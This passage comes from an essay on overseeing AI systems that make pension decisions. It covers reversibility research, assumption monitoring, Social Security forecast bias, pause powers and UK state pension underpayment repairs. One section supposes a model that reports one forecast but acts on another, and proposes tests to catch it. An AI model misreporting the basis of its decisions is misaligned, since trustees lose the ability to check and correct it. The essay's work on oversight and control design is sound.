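| Device | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness | Best use in a pension scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule or power ends | Renewal becomes routine, or a useful rule lapses by accident | The AI system's authority to make decisions |
| Scheduled review | Everything continues | Reviewers can find a problem and change nothing | Assumptions and formulas |
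| Cap on committed assets | Existing commitments continue, but new ones can't exceed the cap | A market fall can breach it without any new commitment | Toll roads and other assets that are hard to sell |

A sunset clause is Jefferson's proposal on a small scale, and it does the same damage if it applies to pensions that people have already earned. It does much less harm if it applies to the AI system. The system's authority could expire every three years unless the trustees renewed it. If it expired, the promises made to members would stand and the scheme would fall back on a simple rule. The trustees have to choose that rule in advance, or they will renew the system because they have no alternative.

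A review needs a date and a list of possible outcomes. The Swedish bill includes a commitment to evaluate the new accelerator but no date for doing so, which makes the review easy to postpone.

A cap on total commitments lets one board use up the whole allowance. An annual limit divides it more fairly. If trustees commit no more than 1% of the fund each year to twenty-year contracts, the total settles at about 20%, and every board has some room to choose. The cap also needs a margin for falling markets. If a £100 million fund has committed £20 million and its other assets fall by 40%, the committed share rises from 20% to 29%, just when the trustees may need cash.

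### Teaching AI agents to prefer reversible actions

AI researchers have tried to build a preference for revisable decisions into the agent itself. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an early method, which subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward whenever an action makes other situations harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all situations. A situation's reachability is the highest expected value of γᴺ the agent can achieve, where γ is a discount factor and N is the number of steps needed to get there.

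Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.95 and the situation to be reached is holding the whole fund in cash. Without the toll road contract, the fund could get there in one year, so reachability is 0.95. With the contract, it would take twenty years, so reachability falls to 0.36, a loss of 0.59. If γ were 1, reachability would be the probability of ever getting there, which is 1 with or without the contract, so the agent would treat a twenty-year commitment as fully reversible.

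Two later methods changed what the agent has to preserve. Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alex Turner and others, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them. This discourages the agent from gaining power as well as from losing options. Krakovna and others then proposed rewarding an agent for remaining able to carry out tasks it might receive later. For a pension scheme, those tasks could be the policies later trustees might want to adopt.

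Researchers tested these methods mostly in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent might, for example, have to reach a goal without pushing a box into a corner for good. Since 2025, much of the work has moved to language-model agents that send emails, edit files and make payments. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts their actions into four classes:

- actions that change nothing in the outside world, such as looking up a balance;
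- actions with an exact inverse;
- actions that the agent can only compensate for, at some cost;
- actions that nothing can compensate for.

It argues that a better model, prompt or planner can't make an action already taken easier to undo. Only changes to the tools or the workflow can, such as adding a way to cancel or moving the irreversible step to the end. For pensions, this means negotiating a break clause in a contract may do more good than training the model to be careful.

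*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives each action a graded reversibility score and works out the steps needed to recover from it, so a person can inspect them before approving the action. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) also proposes reversibility classes for agents' actions and cites relative reachability as earlier work.

Recent robotics results are less encouraging. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) varied how irreversible mistakes were in five physics simulators. As irreversibility increased, robots that had to learn without resets got permanently stuck, while robots that were reset after each attempt kept learning. A safety monitor detected danger accurately, but it prevented failure only when the robot could still avoid getting stuck. Otherwise it could only call for human help. A pension scheme also has to learn without resets, so an accurate warning is useful only if the trustees have kept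 a way to change course.

None of this is good evidence about how an agent would handle law or finance. In a gridworld, every possible situation is known, so a program can calculate which ones remain reachable. Whether a pension fund can leave a contract depends on the other party, the courts and what buyers will pay that year. Refunding money may not reverse a decision either. If a pension scheme cancels a promise after twenty years and returns the contributions, the worker can't go back and save differently.

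The gridworld methods also use inaction as the safe baseline, which makes little sense for a pension. If the worker who pays in £3,000 a year leaves it in cash that only keeps up with inflation, she will have £120,000 in 2066 instead of the £285,000 she would have at a 4% return. A system that learned to avoid irreversible actions by doing nothing could cause that loss without receiving a penalty.

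### How much authority to give an AI system

The right amount of authority depends on how hard a decision is to reverse, how quickly errors show, and how much people rely on the decision when they plan their lives. The table lists a suggested limit for each combination.

| Cost of reversal | Speed of learning | Value of reliance | Example | Authority for the AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Fast | Low | Wording of a reminder letter | Decides alone, and staff check samples |
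| Low | Fast | High | Paying monthly pensions | Carries out a fixed rule but can't change the amounts |
| Low | Slow | Low | Mix of listed shares and bonds | Decides within set ranges, under authority that expires |
| Low | Slow | High | Default contribution rate | Recommends, and trustees give notice of any change |
| High | Fast | Low | Moving to a new administrator | Runs a pilot, then trustees decide |
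| High | Fast | High | Giving up a guarantee with a known exit charge | Explains, and the member decides after a waiting period and human advice |
| High | Slow | Low | Twenty-year toll road contract | Prepares options, and trustees decide within a cap |
| High | Slow | High | Formula for lifetime pensions | Supplies analysis only, and trustees decide and fix the rule for adjusting it |

These limits rest on judgment, since no experiment has compared them over decades. They are strictest where the overseer would be slow to discover a mistake and would find it hard to undo.

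Someone other than the AI system's developer should decide which row applies. Trustees should also classify a series of decisions by its total effect. A system that puts 0.5% of the fund into a ten-year contract every month will have committed 60% of it after ten years, although no single contract would have looked large enough to need the trustees' approval.

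## Finding errors before the harm falls due

Limits on an AI system's authority work best when someone notices a wrong decision in time to correct it. Nobody can check in 2031 whether a worker who joined a pension scheme in 2026 will have enough to live on after 2066, but trustees can check the assumptions behind the forecast of her income. Data on charges, contributions, deaths, inflation and returns start to arrive in the first year, so they can compare each assumption with the data and revise it while there is still time to act.

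### Checking one assumption at a time

Suppose a scheme's model expects 300 pensioners to die each year, but the true death rate is 5% lower, so only 285 die on average. If deaths are independent of one another, the yearly number has a standard deviation of about √300, or 17.3, so a gap of 15 in one year means little. After T years the total gap is 15T, while its standard error is only 17.3 × √T. The gap reaches two standard errors when

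15T = 2 × 17.3 × √T, so T = 5.3 years.

A scheme that expects 3,000 deaths a year would reach that point in about six months, because each additional member adds information about death rates, though not about returns.

Deaths are not fully independent, since a bad flu season affects many people at once. If such shocks typically move the yearly death rate by 3%, the scheme with 300 deaths a year needs about seven years to detect an error. One with 30,000 needs 18 months, instead of the three weeks it would need if deaths were independent, so pooling data across schemes shortens the wait only up to a point.

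| Assumption | True figure | Time to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Charges of 0.5% a year | Anything else | Immediate, from the invoices |
| 10% of 5,000 members leave each year | 11% | About nine months |
| 300 deaths a year | 285 | About five years |
| Inflation averages 2%, varying by 1.5 points | 3% | At least nine years, and longer if high years come in runs |
| Returns average 4% | 3% | 36 years with a comparison fund, 900 without |

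Splitting up the decision stops the noise in returns from hiding errors in the first four rows, though it doesn't make the last row any easier. Trustees should also watch the total, because separate checks can miss a mistake in how the model combines its assumptions.

### Alarm thresholds and the cost of false alarms

A correct assumption will miss by at least two standard errors in about one year out of 22 by chance. A scheme that tests 20 independent assumptions every year therefore has a 61% annual chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold to three standard errors cuts that chance to 5%, but the error in deaths then takes 12 years to detect instead of five.

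A CUSUM, a running total that factories have long used to catch small faults, makes this trade-off easier to manage. Each year the scheme takes the forecast number of deaths, subtracts the actual number and an allowance of 7.5 (half the gap the CUSUM is meant to catch), and adds the result to the total. If the total falls below zero, the scheme resets it to zero. The alarm goes off when the total reaches a level the trustees chose in advance. The times below are approximate averages.

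| Alarm level | Time to catch the 5% error | Time between false alarms | The same, with 20 such assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 deaths | 5 years | 31 years | 19 months |
| 52 deaths | 7 years | 86 years | 4 years |
| 69 deaths | 9 years | 220 years | 11 years |

With an average pension of £10,000, the extra survivors will have drawn roughly £2 million by year five and nearly £7 million by year nine. The scheme owes them that money either way, but an early alarm lets it collect the money from people who are still paying in rather than from later cohorts. If an investigation costs £50,000, the lowest alarm level looks best.

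False alarms also do harm that is harder to measure. Staff who have investigated several without finding an error may stop looking carefully, and trustees who change an assumption after each one move money between cohorts for no reason. An alarm should therefore start an investigation with a deadline, and trustees should need more evidence than the alarm alone before they change an assumption.

### What actuaries already do

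Pension actuaries have long worked this way. British defined benefit schemes must have a full valuation at least every three years. The actuary recalculates what the scheme holds and owes, compares what happened with what the last valuation assumed, and works out how much the scheme gained or lost from each difference. Warshawsky (2015), in *Critiques of the Social Security Trustees Report*, notes that most American pension plans, public and private, do a similar analysis.

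Suppose a scheme expected to break even in 2029 but has a deficit of £2 million.

| Source | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Returns above forecast | +£5m |
| Inflation above forecast | −£6m |
| Fewer deaths than forecast | −£1m |
| More members leaving than forecast | +£1m |
| Unexplained | −£1m |
| Total | −£2m |

The good returns may have been luck and the inflation error may continue, so the total may be less harmless than it looks. If the unexplained line grows, the calculation or the scheme's records are probably wrong. The actuary should fix the order of the calculation in advance, because longer lives cost more when inflation is also higher, and the order determines which line includes that extra cost. Payments need a separate check against the rules, because errors in them can go unnoticed for a long time, as Britain's underpayments of the state pension did.

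### What a learned model needs as well

An actuary's assumptions are numbers in a signed report, whereas a learned model may choose a portfolio without writing any down. A scheme that uses one needs four additions to normal actuarial practice:

1. Freeze each version. The scheme keeps an exact copy of every version that makes decisions, with its instructions, settings and data sources. If the supplier can update the model silently, five years of forecasts may come from a dozen different models.
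2. Record forecasts in advance. With every decision, the model gives a range for deaths, inflation and the other components in each coming year. The scheme stores these where neither the model nor the supplier can edit them.
3. Test whether the forecasts matter. A model may report one forecast and act on another. Reviewers can tell it to assume a return of 3% instead of 4% and see whether its recommendation changes in a sensible way.
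4. Rerun old cases on each new version before it takes over.

Rerunning the old model on new data separates the effect of new information from the effect of a new model. Suppose the old model put 60% of the fund in shares using 2026 data. Given 2029 data, it puts 57% in shares, while the new model puts in 48%. Three percentage points of the change are then due to new information and nine to the new model. The trustees should ask the supplier to justify the nine points.

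A rerun cannot show that the new version forecasts better, because of look-ahead leakage. Only the forecasts that the new version records from now on count towards its track record.

### How US Social Security's forecasts drifted

Good data and expert staff don't guarantee that an institution will correct its own errors. US Social Security pays retirement and disability benefits to tens of millions of people, and its Office of the Chief Actuary forecasts the programme's finances 75 years ahead. Kashin, King and Soneji (2015) compared these forecasts with what happened in *Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in US Social Security Administration Forecasts*. They say nobody had published a systematic and comprehensive evaluation since the forecasts began in 1942.

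One of the main measures is the cost rate, the programme's yearly cost as a percentage of taxable earnings. *Explaining Systematic Bias and Nontransparency in U.S. Social Security Administration Forecasts*, a second paper by Kashin, King and Soneji, gives the average errors. A negative error means the forecast was too low.

| Forecast of the cost rate | Made before 2000 | Made from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
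| One year ahead | +0.05 points | −0.52 points |
| Five years ahead | +0.10 points | −1.38 points |

The later five-year error is roughly a tenth of the programme's cost. Errors in other financial measures also made the programme look healthier than it was.

Part of the problem was that people lived longer than the actuaries expected. The 2005 report forecast that a man of 65 in 2010 would live another 16.6 years, but the actual figure was 17.9. Kashin and colleagues estimate that this error alone meant about 151,000 more male pensioners. Of the 29 yearly reports that gave a range for this figure, only one included the true value. The 28 misses are not independent, because all the reports were forecasting the same year. The cost of the mortality errors also grew smoothly from year to year, which is more worrying because the actuaries could have used past errors to improve the next forecast.

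The recession of 2007–2009 explains only part of this. Death rates usually fall when unemployment rises, but the researchers estimate that the recession would have lowered them by about 2.3%. The errors in the 2010 report correspond to 5.2% for men and 7.6% for women.

To explain the drift, Kashin and colleagues interviewed people throughout the forecasting and policy process. Until 2011 the actuaries had to choose 210 long-run rates of decline in mortality, one for each combination of five age groups, two sexes, seven causes of death and three scenarios. Nobody can keep that many linked judgments consistent, and one set of forecasts implied that men in their early fifties would eventually be less likely to die of heart disease than men in their late forties. Politicians were also fighting over the programme's future, and the actuaries "hunkered down" to protect their forecasts from pressure.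 The researchers argue that this also led them to shut out real changes in the data. For example, deaths among 85-year-old men fell by 0.3% a year in the 1990s and 2.6% a year in the following decade.

The statistical findings are stronger than this explanation, which relies on confidential interviews that others can't check. Warshawsky, a former Treasury official who had helped prepare the reports, found the same one-sided errors in one-year spending forecasts. But he saw no evidence that anyone had pressed the chief actuary to change assumptions, and he thought competition from the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts also made the actuary's office defensive. A trustee then in office, writing for the Mercatus Center, agreed that the critics' facts were essentially correct but disputed their interpretation.

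#### The actuaries' reply

The actuaries gave their fullest answer on mortality before the two papers came out. In a January 2013 note for the Social Security Administration, four of them replied to a newspaper article by King and Soneji. They pointed out that the 1983 report had forecast a life expectancy at 65 of 18.8 years in 2010, for men and women together, and the actual figure was about 18.7. They also said they change their methods in small steps because a sudden jump could affect national policy. Pension Pulse's *Social Security On The Fritz?* (2015) reports that a spokesman cited this note when the papers came out.

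The 1983 forecast was accurate partly because two errors cancelled out. Kashin and colleagues found that reports from the mid-1980s put men's life expectancy too low and women's too high. Testing only the combined figure would have missed both errors.

As chief actuary, Goss (2016) defended to Congress the slow pace at which the trustees change long-run assumptions. In *Social Security's Solvency Challenge*, he said they should change an assumption only when evidence has accumulated and there is reason to expect the change to last. This amounts to a very high threshold for raising an alarm, and it has worked well for one assumption and badly for another.

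The trustees were right to wait before changing their mortality assumptions. An outside panel recommended in 2015 that they assume faster improvement in mortality, but improvement had slowed markedly since 2009, and the panel's chair later said she was glad the trustees had not followed the advice.

Waiting to revise the fertility assumption was a mistake. Tables that Goss sent to Congress show that all six reports from 2007 to 2012 forecast between 2.03 and 2.07 children per woman for 2013. The actual figure was about 1.85. He thought the fall might be temporary, because surveys found that women still expected to have more than two children. The trustees assumed 2.0 for the long run in 2016 and still assumed 1.90 in 2025. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) gives 1.75, and the Washington Examiner's *Social Security outlook dimmed by still-optimistic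 fertility projections* (2026) reports that some experts think even this is too high.

#### What has changed since

Outsiders can now check more of the record. Goss's tables compare forecasts with outcomes for 20 measures from 2005 to 2015, though he supplied them at a congressman's request. According to the Mercatus Center article, the annual report also compares each year's income and spending with the forecasts in the previous five reports.

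In *Social Security*, a Congressional Research Service report, Huston (2023) evaluated forecasts made since 1983 and found that the projected cost rate was off by an average of 0.17 points one year ahead, 0.78 points five years ahead and 0.91 points ten years ahead. These averages ignore whether each forecast was too high or too low and combine reports from before and after 2000, so they can't show whether the one-sided errors have stopped. Trustees who monitor an AI system should record the sign of every error, because a forecaster who is always one point too optimistic has the same average absolute error as one who is a point too high half the time and a point too low the other half.

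The Social Security Administration breaks down each year's change in its 75-year balance by cause. The balance is the gap between income and cost as a percentage of taxable earnings. In 2026 it fell from −3.82% to −4.42%, and lower fertility accounted for 0.35 points of the fall (Social Security Administration, 2026). The breakdown shows why the forecast changed, but not whether earlier forecasts were right.

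Even so, the breakdown reveals a flaw in the measure, which leaves out deficits beyond its 75-year window. In Huston's figures, the balance worsened by 3.62 points between 1983 and 2023, and 2.32 of those points came from moving the window forward. As the Social Security Administration (2025) explains, the balance would have fallen even if every forecast had come true. Each year, the window loses a year from the start and gains one with a large deficit at the end. Most of the decline was therefore predictable in 1983, and an AI system with a fixed planning period can hide future costs in the same way.

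A forecast can also worsen while its headline figure stays stable. The Social Security Trustees' last 15 reports have all predicted that the programme's reserves will run out between 2033 and 2035, but over the same period the 75-year shortfall grew from 2.67% to 4.42%. The *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) notes that in 2013, improvements in method offset the effects of a tax law and of much lower death rates than expected. The balance barely changed that year, although the assumption about death rates, one of the most important in the forecast, had been wrong.

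### A weakness that many funds shared

Checking each pension scheme separately can miss a weakness that many schemes share. Many British defined benefit schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI), which means holding assets that rise and fall in value with the pensions the scheme has promised. They mostly hold government bonds (gilts), and often borrow part of the money to buy them so that they can keep the rest of the fund in shares or property.

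Suppose a scheme has put £30 million into an LDI fund, which borrows another £70 million and buys gilts. If long-term interest rates rise by one percentage point, the gilts and the scheme's promises both lose about 20% of their value.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the scheme's promises | £100m | £80m |
| Gilts in the LDI fund | £100m | £80m |
| The LDI fund's borrowing | £70m | £70m |
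| Scheme's stake in the LDI fund | £30m | £10m |
| Scheme's other assets | £70m | £70m |
| Funding ratio | 100% | 100% |

The LDI fund now holds £8 of gilts for every £1 of the scheme's money, up from £3.33, although by the usual measure nothing has gone wrong. To restore the old ratio, the fund must either get £14 million in cash from the scheme within days or sell £47 million of gilts.

After the UK government announced large tax cuts on 23 September 2022, the interest rate on 30-year gilts rose by more than a percentage point in under a week. The liability-driven investment (LDI) funds used by many pension schemes sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down and forced more sales. The Bank of England stepped in on 28 September and had bought £19.3 billion of gilts by mid-October. Rising rates had improved most schemes' funding ratios that year, so a normal valuation would not have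 revealed the risk.

Many schemes relying on one AI model could create a similar problem. Each scheme would be tested on the assumption that it could sell without moving the market, but the model might lead them all to sell on the same morning. A thousand schemes like the one in the table would be trying to sell £47 billion of gilts. The parallel isn't exact, because borrowing forced the LDI funds to sell, while a scheme without debts can wait. A shared model could also cause harm slowly, for instance by overestimating returns for every scheme, and then no crisis would reveal the error.

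A board of trustees cannot see how many others use the same model. Suppliers should tell the regulator how much money each version of the model influences, and the regulator should run stress tests in which every user trades in the same direction. Trustees can ask their supplier for that figure and limit how much their scheme borrows.

### Keeping a comparison group after launch

Comparing actual deaths or contributions with a forecast shows whether the forecast was wrong, but not whether the AI system made members better off. To judge that, trustees need to estimate what would have happened without the system. One way to do this is to introduce it in stages. A pension scheme with many employers could draw lots to decide which third of them gets the new system in 2027, which in 2028 and which in 2029. Until 2029, the employers still waiting serve as a comparison group.

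This works for enrolment and guidance, but it ends too soon to detect effects that take ten years. The scheme can therefore keep a small group on the old system for longer. Suppose it has 20,000 members, and about 80% are still paying in after three years. With an equal split, the smallest difference in that share the scheme could detect at two standard errors would be about 1.1 percentage points. Keeping only 10% on the old system would raise this to 1.9 points, but far fewer people would miss out if the new system is better. If the scheme assigns whole employers instead of individuals, it needs more members for the same precision.

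The ethical objection is that trustees owe a duty to every member, and shouldn't give some of them a worse pension to learn something useful for others. The usual reply is that nobody yet knows which system is worse, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first when not everyone can switch at once. That reply becomes less convincing as evidence builds up, so the scheme should set in advance what result would end the comparison. It could also promise to compensate the group that did worse, which can repair much of a pension loss, but the trustees should decide before they begin who would pay.

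For investments, it is simpler to split the money instead of the members. The scheme could leave 10% of the fund under a simple rule and give everyone the same blended return. If the AI system earns 4% and the simple rule 3%, this costs the worker who pays in £3,000 a year about £6,600 by 2066. If the figures are the other way round, she gains about £5,200. Detecting the difference could still take decades, but no member is worse off than another in the meantime.

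A comparison is most informative when both sides share the same errors. Kashin and colleagues had argued that Social Security's forecast errors were larger than the estimated effects of most proposed reforms. The economist Peter Diamond objected, using the example of a very small policy change. Forecasts with and without such a change contain almost the same errors, so the difference between them can be accurate even if both are wrong. Kashin, King and Soneji (2016), in *Scoring Social Security Proposals*, replied that real reforms are large and complicated, so the errors don't cancel. If both forecasts have an error variance of V and their errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the difference is

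2V × (1 − r).

If a simulator's errors in scoring two models each have variance V, the error in the difference between the scores has variance V/10 when the two errors have a correlation of 0.95, but V when the correlation is 0.5. Trustees can therefore use a shared simulator to judge a small update to their model, but should trust it much less when comparing the model with a completely redesigned one.

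### Who can stop the system

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The same office at Social Security produced the forecasts, certified that they were reasonable and defended them in public, while outside panels could only advise. Auditors gave the projections a clean opinion every year from 2006, according to the Social Security Administration, while the one-sided errors continued. A pension scheme should divide these powers among people who don't depend on the system's success.

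| Who | What they can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Any member of the monitoring staff | Pause new decisions for a week | Give the trustees a reason |
| An independent reviewer | Pause a version until the trustees answer an alarm in writing | Cannot choose the replacement |
| The trustees | Overrule a decision or switch to the simple rule | Record the reason and what they expect to happen |
| The regulator | Stop a version in every scheme that uses it | Spread the switch over time, so that schemes don't all trade at once |

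Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it, which should need a vote of the full board. The supplier can raise an alarm but should not be able to block a pause. A pause must leave pension payments and existing protection against interest rate changes in place, or it could do more harm than the error.

People can also misuse an override. Trustees who dislike cutting pensions might overrule every cut the system recommends, much as Swedish politicians softened their country's pension formula before its first use. The scheme should therefore record what the system would have done and score the trustees' forecasts the same way as the model's.

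Reviewers also need to stay skilled enough to recognise a mistake, which is difficult if the system is usually right and they mostly approve its work. Cancer specialists' expertise declined while they used AI in the year-long study, which is a reason for reviewers to practise from the start. For one case in ten, they could write their own recommendation before seeing the model's. For one week a year, the scheme could run on the simple rule, with staff doing the calculations themselves.

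One way to measure whether this is working is to plant errors in proposals, as when choosing evaluators for training. If reviewers find 80% of planted errors one year and 60% the next, the drop reaches two standard errors only with at least 40 planted errors in each year. If the success rate falls, the trustees should reduce the system's authority until reviewers can again find its mistakes.

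## Keeping records and repairing harm found decades later

Even a pension scheme that monitors its AI system closely will discover some errors only after members have retired, when it can no longer change the decision and can only pay people what they lost. Britain has been trying to make this kind of repair since 2020, when the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it had been paying many pensioners too little, in some cases since 1985. People made these mistakes without AI, while working with complicated rules and old computer systems, but the attempt to correct them is a useful guide to what an AI system's errors might require.

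### How the state pension errors arose and stayed hidden

The errors concerned three increases that depend on events later in life. A married woman could get more when her husband reached pension age, a widow could inherit part of her husband's pension, and people with small pensions could get a minimum amount at 80. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the underpayment of State Pension* (2021) reports that caseworkers had to set a reminder by hand for such events. Some forgot to do so, and others delayed acting on reminders because DWP gave priority to new claims. Assessing one person meant checking at least three computer systems and applying rules that only a small group of specialists fully understood. After DWP moved the work to a few national centres, different teams handled different parts of a case and nobody was responsible for the whole award.

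DWP's checks missed the problem for years. From 2009, its quality reviewers checked whether staff had correctly handled recent changes, such as a new address, but not whether the total payment was right. DWP also measured errors by sampling, but the amount at stake in any one year was too small to stand out. The errors affected about 0.9% of people on the older basic pension, so a random sample of 1,000 would include about nine affected people. Nine small errors would look like unrelated mistakes unless someone checked whether they had the same cause, and DWP had no routine process for doing that.

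Two outsiders, former pensions minister Steve Webb and journalist Tanya Jefferies, began sending DWP examples of underpaid pensioners in January 2020 and published an estimate of the total in May. DWP scanned its whole system in August and confirmed a significant problem. Individual complaints have remained useful since then. Which?'s *New state pension error impacting widows* reports that Webb later heard from four people DWP had wrongly told they could not inherit any state pension.

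### What the correction achieved

DWP began reviewing cases in January 2021. According to the National Audit Office, it first expected the review to take over six years, but then planned to increase staff from 184 to 544 and finish by the end of 2023. The final figures, in DWP's *State Pension underpayments* (2025), cover the period up to March 2025.

| Group | Cases reviewed | Underpayments found | Average arrears |
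|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 321,439 | 47,004 | £5,553 |
| Widowed | 465,316 | 50,261 | £11,725 |
| Over 80 | 90,753 | 33,683 | £2,203 |

The review found 130,948 underpayments worth £804.7 million. More than a third of the over-80 cases were wrong, even though birthdays are among the easiest events for a computer to track. The total was hard to predict. In 2021, DWP estimated that 134,000 people had been underpaid just over £1 billion, and it later estimated as many as 237,000 people and £1.46 billion, according to Which?'s *State pension underpayments hit £670m*.

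Not all of this money reached pensioners. The count includes cases where the arrears only cancelled out an overpayment of another benefit, or where the pensioner had died and DWP could not find an estate to pay. In The House's *Pensioners have been short-changed by more than £1bn*, the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee said that about 40,000 of the original 134,000 had died unpaid. DWP did not expect to trace the next of kin for about 15,000 of them.

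Deleted records made this worse. For data protection reasons, DWP normally destroyed its files four years after a pensioner and any spouse had died, a practice it stopped only in 2021. GB News' *State pension warning* describes relatives who waited years for an answer, then learned by letter that DWP had abandoned the case because the records no longer existed. Flanagan's *State pension errors and underpayments* reports that DWP plans to start deleting files again but has not said when. Webb warned that this could make errors "virtually impossible to fix".

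In the first six months of the correction, staff working by hand with the same complicated rules made new mistakes. The National Audit Office also thought DWP might have falsely reassured some people who asked about their pensions. DWP then strengthened its checks. Baroness Sherlock, a minister, later wrote that outside bodies had validated the computer scans that picked out cases for review.

People who received their arrears usually got no interest. DWP had paid some interest at its discretion, but stopped in January 2021 to match its other correction exercises. If prices rise by 3% a year, £100 owed in 1985 but paid in 2020 buys what £36 would have bought in 1985. A lump sum could also reduce a pensioner's entitlement to help with housing or social care.

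The review left out other people. Before 2008, a woman whose husband reached pension age after her had to make a new claim to benefit from his contributions. DWP decided that it had made no error if she never claimed, and it will backdate a new claim by only 12 months. Trustees who promise to repair an AI system's errors will also have to decide what counts as an error.

### Missing credits for parents and carers

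A second correction has gone much worse. Between 1978 and 2010, Home Responsibilities Protection protected the state pensions of people who stayed at home to look after children or disabled adults. Before May 2000, parents could claim child benefit without giving the National Insurance number that identifies their contribution record, so many never received the protection. DWP estimated that this affected about 194,000 people and set aside £1.15 billion.

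Which?'s *State pension error impacting mothers* explains that DWP could not identify these people for certain or correct their records automatically, so HMRC, the tax authority, wrote to people who might qualify and asked them to apply. By March 2025 it had sent 370,018 letters, but DWP had found arrears in only 12,379 cases, worth £104 million. Government research into the poor response, summarised by Flanagan, found that many recipients did not understand the letter or recognise the scheme's name, some suspected a scam, and others struggled with the online tools.

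LCP's *Government ‘as good as gives up’ on mothers missing millions in state pensions* reports that DWP cut from 90% to 8% the share of eligible people it expected to claim, removed £1 billion from its accounts and planned to pay only another £29.8 million. (Webb is a partner at LCP, a pensions consultancy.) DWP no longer expected to repair most of the errors, though it had not found fewer of them. About 43,000 of the 194,000 people had already died, and MoneyWeek's *Millions of state pension records ‘set to be deleted’* gives an estimate of £127 million for what they lost. An earlier correction exercise, over a decade ago, had paid £83 million, according to Shaw (2025), in *More than £800m of state pension underpayments identified in correction drive*.

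The work continues in 2026. In March, Walker (2026) passed on reports of long delays in processing claims. The pensions minister told parliament on 21 October that HMRC was still contacting people and had rewritten its letters to make them clearer (Campbell and Bell, *State Retirement Pensions*, 2026). The latest published count of repayments still appears to be the one for March 2025. DWP estimates that it underpaid state pensions by £390 million from all causes in 2025–26, or 0.3% of what it spent on them (National Audit Office, *Report on Accounts*, 2026).

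### What carries over to AI systems

An AI system is unlikely to miss that a person has turned 80, and once someone knows what to look for, a computer can recheck a million cases overnight. But while a caseworker's slip affects one person, a model that misapplies a rule may do so for everyone in the same position, which makes the error easier to spot but much more harmful.

Repair is harder for investment decisions because a portfolio, unlike a state pension, has no correct amount that anyone with the records can recalculate. If the worker who joins in 2026 retires with £226,000 instead of £285,000, the low return does not prove anyone made a mistake. An investigator in 2066 has to work out what a competent decision-maker would have done with the information available in 2026, and hindsight will make almost any bad result look foreseeable.

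The lesson from the failed letters also applies to AI systems. Schemes should recalculate and pay automatically wherever they can, because most people won't claim money they don't know they have lost. This requires a reliable link between each decision and the people it affected, which the child benefit forms lacked.

### What has to survive until 2066

| Record | What it would help an investigator establish | How it could disappear |
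|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including market data as first published and any documents the system looked up | Whether the facts were wrong | A database replaces old figures with revised ones |
| The exact model version, ideally its weights (the numbers it learned in training), with the software that runs it | Whether the system would make the same decision again | The supplier retires the model or closes |
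| Instructions, including the approved weight for each cohort and all limits | Whether people asked for the wrong thing | Someone edits them without keeping the old text |
| The decision, the reasons given and the rejected options | Whether the case for it was sound in 2026 | Staff keep only a summary |
| Approvals, objections and overrides | Who decided, and what they knew | They stay in personal email accounts |
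| The members affected, with any later transfers | Whom to pay | People move, change their names or die |

Checking an AI system's stated reasons by changing its inputs requires a working model. A scheme that only rents access to a model should therefore run a few hundred of these tests in 2026 and keep the answers, because it may be impossible to run them later.

Storing a model's weights costs little. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, the scheme can store its own copy. Otherwise it depends on the developer to keep one. Anthropic publicly committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the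 company exists. This helps, but it doesn't guarantee that customers can access the weights or that the weights will outlast the company. Trustees who want more could ask the supplier to deposit a copy with an independent custodian, who would release it to investigators under agreed conditions.

A preserved model may still not reproduce its old decision exactly, because many models generate text partly at random and chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. Investigators should run each case many times to see how often the original recommendation appears.

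Organisations also lose records when they change their systems. If a scheme moves its files every eight years and has a 5% chance of losing a given record each time, the record has a 77% chance of surviving five moves. If someone else keeps a second copy that faces the same risk independently, the chance that at least one copy survives rises to 95%.

The scheme will need some records for much longer than forty years. A worker aged 25 in 2026 could live until the 2090s and leave a younger spouse with a pension. British data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, but does not set a general number of years. The scheme can state in advance that it keeps the records to settle claims by members and their survivors, and it can store names separately from the technical records.

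### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed record-keeping rules only for systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers and users must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Suppliers must keep technical documents for ten years after the system goes on the market, and each country must arrange for its authorities to retain access if a supplier goes bankrupt. Suppliers must also monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime. For a pension model, that duty could end when a new version replaces it in 2029, even though its decisions still bind people.

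These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. A system already in use before the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so the duties may never cover a model that makes a decision in 2026. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU, but it usually will not cover a British scheme with only British members.

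Most decisions by a pension fund would not count as high-risk. The list of high-risk systems includes those that help public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits, which would cover state pension claims. It also includes pricing and risk assessment for individuals in life insurance, which might cover some annuities. It does not mention choosing a fund's investments or setting its benefit formula. A system that checks state pension claims can therefore face stricter record-keeping rules than one that manages a large pension fund's investments.

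The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software (including AI) as a product and lets people claim for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. The right to claim normally ends after ten years, or after 25 if an injury was slow to appear. The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and lost or corrupted data, but not purely financial loss, so someone whose pension is small because of a bad forecast has no claim under it.

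In England and Wales, the Limitation Act 1980 sets most of the deadlines:

- For breach of contract, a claimant has six years from the breach, or 12 if the parties signed the contract as a deed.
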